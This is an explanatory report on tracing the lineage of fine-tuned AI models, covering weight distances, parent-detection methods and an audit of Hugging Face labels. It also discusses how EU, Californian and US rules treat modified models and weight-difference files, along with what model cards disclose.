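Anyone who publishes a weight difference has to name its base, because nobody could use the file otherwise. If they name the wrong base, the combined model will usually produce nonsense and users will notice, though a close relative of the true base might work well enough to hide the mistake. Complete weights run whatever the page says about their origin. For example, somebody could merge an adapter into a gated model, upload the result without a parent tag and choose any licence they liked.

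People may have reasons to lie about a model's parent. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, consider a person who hides a model's parent to disguise unauthorised copying, and another who falsely claims that somebody else's successful model descends from their own. In both cases, the model's weights are better evidence of its parent than its label is.

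The simplest test is to subtract one model from the other and see how much is left:

distance = size of (model − suspected parent) ÷ size of suspected parent

The size of a list of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a parent has the weights 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10, and a fine-tune has 0.52, −0.20 and 0.07, the difference is 0.02, 0 and −0.03, which has a size of 0.036. Dividing that by the parent's size, 0.548, gives a distance of 6.6%. An unrelated model with the weights −0.31, 0.44 and 0.02 is at a distance of 189% from the same parent. When models have billions of weights, a small distance is almost impossible to get by chance.

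Comparing two models' weights works only if the models have the same shape and store their weights in the same order. Removing layers, changing the vocabulary, or reordering the units within a layer spoils the comparison, even though reordering has no effect on the model's answers.

Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, proposes a distance without these limitations. It works in three steps:

1. For each layer, calculate quantities that stay the same however the units in the layer are ordered.
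2. Use the model's own vocabulary tables to convert these quantities into a table of how strongly the layer connects each token with every other. If this includes only tokens that both models have, the tables from two models are the same size, even if the models aren't.
3. Treat each layer's table as a direction in a space with very many dimensions, and measure how far the directions of one model overlap with those of the other.

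The result is an angle D, given by

cos D = overlap ÷ √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of independent directions in the two models. D is 0 for models that are the same in every respect the method measures, and about 1.571 (a right angle) for models with nothing in common. Suppose someone deletes 4 layers from a model with 28. All 24 remaining layers overlap with the original, so cos D is 24 ÷ √(24 × 28), or 0.926, which makes D about 0.388. Ritch did this to a small Qwen model and measured 0.388.

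These are typical distances for other relationships:

| Relationship between two models | D |
|---|---|
| Original and 8-bit copy | 0.020 |
| Parent and fine-tune (median of 59 pairs) | 0.141 |
| Parent and merged model (median of 32) | 0.146 |
| Original and 4-bit copy | 0.258 |
| Parent and child after long further training (median of 9) | 1.441 |
| Parent and child after cutting down and retraining (median of 2) | 1.565 |
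| Independent models from different developers (median) | 1.568 |

Ordinary fine-tunes are easy to recognise. In a test on 83 known parents and children, the method missed one pair, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Meta had made the smaller model by cutting down the larger one and then training it to imitate larger models. After that much change, the weights look almost as if Meta had trained the model from scratch. A low value of D is therefore strong evidence that two models are related, while a high value is much weaker evidence that they are unrelated.

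### Checking 101 declared parents

In November 2026 Ritch used the method to audit 101 parent labels on Hugging Face. The results contradicted two of them, one on a supposed fine-tune of Google's Gemma 2 and the other on a supposed derivative of Llama 3.2. In both cases D was 1.5706 radians, almost exactly a right angle.

Neither result proves the label is wrong. The second model's name suggests half a billion weights, but its listed parent has one billion. Its maker may have cut the parent down and retrained it, which is the kind of change the method missed in the test. The Gemma case is harder to explain this way, because the model's name suggests the same size as its parent.

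A subtler error may be more common. Ritch found 11 models that were related to their listed parent but much closer to another member of the same family. Eight of them came from a single project, whose page named Qwen3-1.7B as the parent. By simple subtraction, they were 9.5% away from that model but only 0.09% away from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version that Alibaba had not yet trained to follow instructions. The project had probably started from the base version and listed the wrong parent. That would be an easy and innocent mistake, but it could mislead someone who wanted to know whether a model had inherited its parent's safety training.

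A test set from an earlier research project listed one of Nvidia's reasoning models as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's own page gives a different parent, with 1.5 billion weights. Spanner detected no relationship to Qwen2.5-7B, and Ritch concluded that the test set's label was wrong.

The audit found two disagreements in 101, which is reassuring for the census by Laufer and colleagues because it depends on these labels. But Ritch chose the models, many of them Qwen derivatives, to explore certain families rather than sampling at random from the 3.3 million models then on the site. The audit also covered only models that declared a parent. Someone hiding a model's origin would more likely omit the tag than falsify it, and finding such models would mean comparing untagged uploads with every likely parent. That now seems affordable. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8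 billion weights each with one another takes about 17 hours and $30 of computing, excluding download time.

Ritch did not test the method against anyone trying to defeat it, and warns that an attacker might be able to disguise a model's descent. The method is therefore best suited to catching mistakes and careless copying. Whoever runs the test also needs the weights of both models. If the suspected parent is gated, an outside auditor has to obtain access or ask the developer to run the comparison.

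### Which model came first?

The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which is the parent. Which model is the parent could be the main question in a licence dispute. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) identify the parent using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness.

Suppose one fine-tune of a parent raises only the first weight by 0.01, and another raises only the second weight by 0.01. The changes from the parent to the two fine-tunes are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. The change from the first fine-tune to the parent lowers the first weight, and the change from the first fine-tune to the other lowers the first weight and raises the second. Both of these changes undo the first fine-tune's training, so they point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.71. The test computes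 this cosine from each of two models and identifies the one with the lower value as the parent.

The test correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of pairs drawn from 176 language models in 16 families, and in up to 90% for image generators. The test can go wrong when two fine-tunes changed the weights in similar ways, especially if one changed them much less than the other. If the first fine-tune's change is a tenth the size of the witness's, a cosine above 0.05 between the two changes reverses the answer. Two developers who train on the same popular dataset might well produce such a case.

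The test also assumes that an investigator already knows which models belong to the family. When the researchers used it for the harder task of distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings, its accuracy on language models fell to 82%. They scored the test against the labels on Hugging Face. If some of those labels name the wrong sibling, as in Ritch's audit, a few of the test's answers may have been wrongly marked as correct or incorrect.

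Neither method helps with a model that a company offers only through an online service, because outsiders can't get the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the probabilities that a model assigns to given answers. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to the examples in its training data, and its descendants keep some of that increase. If model B shows such increases on every task that model A does, and on one more, A is probably B's parent.

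When given the actual training examples, the method picked the right parent 74% of the time, in small trees where guessing would succeed about 17% of the time or less. That is a good result for a method that doesn't use weights, but the investigator must have every model in the tree and know every task that anyone in the family trained on. A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin would be unlikely to disclose those tasks. The method also can't handle a model with two parents, and merges of that kind made up 4% of the links that Duan and colleagues counted.

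### Private copies and use

All these studies start from files that somebody chose to publish. The LLaMA torrent of 2023 would not have appeared in any of them, and Miqu would have appeared only once people began re-uploading it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* includes only models that were still public when the researchers collected the data, so it omits any upload that its owner or the site had deleted by then, even if thousands of people had downloaded it and still have their copies. This is a serious gap for restricted models, because the copies that Meta or Hugging Face took down are among the most important to count in a study of gates.

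Downloads are also a poor measure of use. They can understate it, because a company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand of its own machines. Automatic downloads can also inflate the count. A widely used program called vLLM downloads an old Meta model, OPT-125M, whenever its developers run their tests, and hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. For some rankings, the researchers therefore counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. This excludes much of the automatic traffic, but also downloads by real users of older models.

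Once a model is on someone's computer, neither its developer nor Hugging Face can normally see what the person does with it. Hawkins and colleagues counted 14.9 million downloads of celebrity models but could not count the images made with them, and they did not cover adapters shared in private groups. They call their results "likely just the tip of the iceberg". That is a guess, but a reasonable one, because people who know that a site forbids what they are making have a reason to share it elsewhere.

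## The EU's rules for modified models, and American proposals

Regulators can't watch private use either, but they can put duties on those who publish models. Under the European Union's AI Act, most of these duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and first supplies it in the EU under their own name in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks to society, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

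Legislators did not specify when someone who fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a provider. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set out its interpretation in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

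### The one-third test

The Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of this is the amount of computing:

operations used for the modification > ⅓ × operations used to train the original

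The limit is relative because fine-tuning a large model takes more computation than fine-tuning a small one on the same data. A modest change to a large model could therefore exceed a fixed limit when an equally modest change to a small model would not.

If a fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵, the level above which the Act presumes such risk. These substitutes are usually stricter than the real limit, because most models in each class took more computing than the minimum. A developer who keeps its training figures secret can therefore subject people who build on its model to a stricter limit.

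Modifiers who cross the threshold have to document only their own changes, and their copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data they added. But if the base model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce risk.

The test applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. Any changes a developer makes to its own model after the main training run count as part of the same model, whatever it names the new version. On this view, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training Kimi K3 further, is legally still K3. The same would be true if Moonshot had published only the weight difference.

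It is less clear who the modifier is in hosted fine-tuning, where the customer supplies the examples and the host does the training. The Commission would decide case by case, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor, which points towards the host as the modifier.

### How far below the line fine-tuning falls

For many language models, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

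operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A convenient example is Vicuna, which LMSYS built from the 33-billion-weight version of LLaMA, though both models predate the rules. Meta trained the LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens, and LMSYS fine-tuned it on about 370 million tokens of conversations.

| | Tokens | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training of LLaMA 33B | 1.4 trillion | 2.8 × 10²³ | 100% |
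| One pass over Vicuna's data | 370 million | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.03% |
| One-third limit | 467 billion | 9.2 × 10²² | 33.3% |

The number of weights is the same in every row, so the share depends only on the number of tokens. LMSYS would have had to train on its data more than 1,200 times to reach the limit. Even the much longer training of K2, the geoscience model, came to well under 1%.

This calculation is the same whether the fine-tuner publishes merged weights, a full weight difference or an adapter. Training an adapter produces a much smaller file, but every example still has to pass through the whole base model, so it saves only about a third of the arithmetic needed for full fine-tuning.

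The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that people who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that most fine-tuning falls outside the duties. It calls the test forward-looking because developers may come to spend much more on modifications. Some already do, since extensive reasoning training can use far more computing than the fine-tunes of 2023. But a developer who does this to its own model is a provider anyway.

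### Is a weight difference a model?

A fine-tuner who crossed the one-third threshold might argue that a weight difference is not a model. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and a weight difference can perform none until a user adds it to the base model. The Commission's guidelines do not mention weight differences or adapters, so they do not settle the question.

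The argument is weak because the Commission's test is based on the training, not the file, and the fine-tuner has developed a complete model, tested it and told people how to assemble it. If the argument were right, any developer could avoid the duties by splitting a model into two downloads. The user who adds the files together would hardly be a better candidate for provider, since they have done no training and may not have supplied the result to anyone.

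Publishing only a difference could leave a fine-tuner with more duties. The Act exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from the documentation duties, but not from those on copyright and training data. To qualify, the provider must make the weights public in a form that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. A difference from a gated base arguably fails this condition, because nobody can use the model without getting the base from another developer.

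The licence must also be free and open-source. According to the European Commission, a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use, as LLaMA's did, or requires separate permission once a product has a certain number of users, as Meta's later Llama licences do. A fine-tuner who has to pass on such terms can't claim the exemption, even if the release is complete.

A gate is compatible with the exemption if it is a reasonable safety measure, such as verifying users, and does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Collecting personal data is harder to reconcile with the exemption, because the Commission treats it like charging money unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. For a gate like the one on Apertus, using the data to warn of faults might count as security, but it is less clear that using it to record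 agreement to a policy would.

A developer can also avoid being the provider by clearly excluding the EU market. Anyone who then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the provider instead. The exclusion has to cover such products too. Meta refuses to license its multimodal Llama 4 models to Europeans but lets them use products that contain the models, so its exclusion may not be enough.

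### Who answers for small changes?

If a fine-tuner stays below the one-third threshold, the original developer is still the provider of the original model, but it is unclear who must document the change. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick finds no answer in the Act or the guidelines, but reads them as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes somebody else made. In practice, perhaps nobody will update the documentation, even though training on new data can give a model different biases and risks.

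The original developer often doesn't know that a modification exists. The Commission says that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above the limit will change a model's systemic risk, which suggests that the developer should account for smaller ones when it assesses its own model. It could, for instance, test a version with the refusals removed, as the Apertus group did, but it can't test a particular adapter that someone else makes two years later.

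The amount of computing used to modify a model is also a poor measure of the danger. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples could undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, and it took almost no computing. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* gives the example of an organisation that fine-tunes an advanced model on hate speech. If only the original developer had duties, nobody would have to test the resulting chatbot.

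One proposal would keep the one-third test and add "consequence scanning", a structured but fairly simple check on what could go wrong. Either test could make a fine-tuner a provider. Training on well-curated industrial data would normally pass this check, but training on a heavily biased source might not, however little computing it took. The proposal counts adapters and LoRA as fine-tuning, so publishing only a small file would not avoid the check.

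Their proposal responds to a draft of the guidelines that had a second computing test for systemic risk. A modifier would have become a provider if the original training and the modification together crossed 10²⁵ operations for the first time. Hacker and Holweg approved of this test because it would stop developers from dividing the work to stay under the threshold. The Commission left the test out of the final rule for modifiers. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the second company added only 22% of the original amount, so the one-third test doesn't make it a provider. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, since the one-third test is only indicative.

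The case for leaving small modifiers alone is mainly that there are so many of them and that many may lack the expertise to test their models. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that full testing of every fine-tune would be onerous for companies without the staff to do it, and also argue that it is usually cheaper to make one developer act at the source than a thousand companies downstream. If a consequence scan took only an hour, scanning the 42,609 adapters for FLUX.1-dev would take more than 20 years of full-time work, mostly on harmless art styles. Many of the hobbyists who made them may not be supplying anything commercially, in which case they would not be providers even under a much lower threshold.

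A lighter scan, limited to fine-tunes for sensitive purposes, would avoid most of that cost. But it would rely on people who make harmful models to recognise and admit that their purposes are sensitive. Fine-tuners who fall outside the AI Act may still face claims for harm under product liability or general tort law, and Hacker and Holweg see this liability as a separate incentive to take care.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

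The EU's 2026 revision of the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, seems to have left the one-third test unchanged. *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no change to it, and the European Commission's help site for the Act still gave the test in April 2026. The Omnibus mostly postpones duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing.

It also bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Suppliers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban is relevant to the deepfake adapters that Hawkins and colleagues counted, but it applies to "systems". Under the Act, even a complete model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A website that lets visitors generate such images with an adapter is plainly covered. A person who uploads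 only the adapter could argue that it is not a system, because it still needs both a base model and an interface.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce model providers' duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

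### California and the American export rule

California's legislature tried a different approach in 2024 with SB 1047, a safety bill for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The bill was meant to keep developers responsible even if somebody else altered their model. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor any "covered model derivative" caused critical harm, such as mass casualties.

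The bill's definition of derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If fine-tuning used more computing than that and cost more than $10 million, the result became a covered model in its own right and the fine-tuner became its developer. Unlike the EU's limit, this one was fixed, but for the smallest covered models it was 30% of the original training computation, nearly the same share as in the EU. One pass over Vicuna's fine-tuning data used about 400,000 times less computing than the bill's limit.

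Each part of the definition referred to a "copy" of the covered model. The merged model on a user's computer is a copy, but a weight difference is not clearly one. The distinction would have mattered little, because the bill made the base model's developer responsible for small modifications, and this duty covered the merged model however users had obtained it. This would have settled the question that Orrick considers open in Europe. It would also have given developers a strong reason not to release weights, since they might have been responsible for derivatives that they mostly could neither see nor withdraw.

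Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to any rule that measures a fine-tune by the amount of computing used to make it.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to disclose how they manage safety risks. It took effect in January 2026. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the law's threshold as 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training, but a developer must have used that much computing itself, so someone who adds a small fine-tune to another company's model is not covered. A difference file also does not fit neatly into the law's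 definition of a foundation model as one that produces general output and suits many tasks.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a short-lived export rule that required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The rule controlled weights rather than working models, so an exporter would have had difficulty arguing that a weight difference was harmless because it could not run alone. A foreign customer who already had the base model could have used the difference to reconstruct the complete model.

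The rule exempted published weights, so it did not cover a fine-tuner who posted a model on the open web, whether as full weights or as a difference. A company that fine-tuned an open model and kept the result private could not claim the exemption for its new weights, although nearly all the training behind them had gone into a public model. This problem was still theoretical. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, one of the biggest open releases of the time, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and no ordinary fine-tune would have raised that to the 10²⁶ threshold. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

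### What model cards leave out

Since most fine-tunes fall below all of these thresholds, people who build on them depend on what uploaders choose to write. Chae and colleagues examined the model cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a card and 85% stated a licence, but only 21.2% mentioned an acceptable-use policy. About three quarters contained words related to safety. This measure is generous, because it would count a card that says only that the model "may generate harmful content".

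Popular models in the sample were no better documented than others. The amount of detail in a model card depended mostly on who had made the model, so a developer comparing two models may find detailed warnings about one and almost nothing about the other, and not know whether the second is safer.

Chae and colleagues are most concerned about what they call hidden heritage. A model may get its refusals or biases from another model that wrote its training examples or graded its answers, and model cards rarely disclose this in a standard way. Releasing a weight difference solves a small part of the problem, because the publisher has to name the base model. But it doesn't reveal other influences, such as the OpenAI model that wrote Alpaca's training examples, which users knew about only because the Stanford group disclosed it.

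Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that records such influences and reports tests under realistic misuse. They also propose a standard acceptable-use policy and a revised version of Apache 2.0 that makes the policy binding. At present, 61.4% of the models have permissive licences, which grant such broad rights that they leave little room for a separate policy. The researchers accept that copyright probably does not protect weights, which would still be a problem for the new licence.

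Chae and colleagues also consider the objection that compulsory disclosure often fails. Privacy notices and similar documents can be expensive to prepare, crowd out more useful information and favour large companies that can afford the paperwork. Chae and colleagues reply that these criticisms concern consumers, whereas people who build on models have the skill to use the information. This addresses whether people can use the disclosures better than whether they can produce them. A hobbyist who trains an adapter on 19 pictures may understand a safety card but have no means of testing for misuse.

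Much of the record could be generated automatically, however. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting sites copy machine-readable histories from each model to its derivatives, with digital signatures to show who wrote them. The original developer would then describe the base model once, and a small fine-tuner would describe only the new data and any models that helped produce it. Adapters would be an easy place to start, since their configuration files already name the base model.
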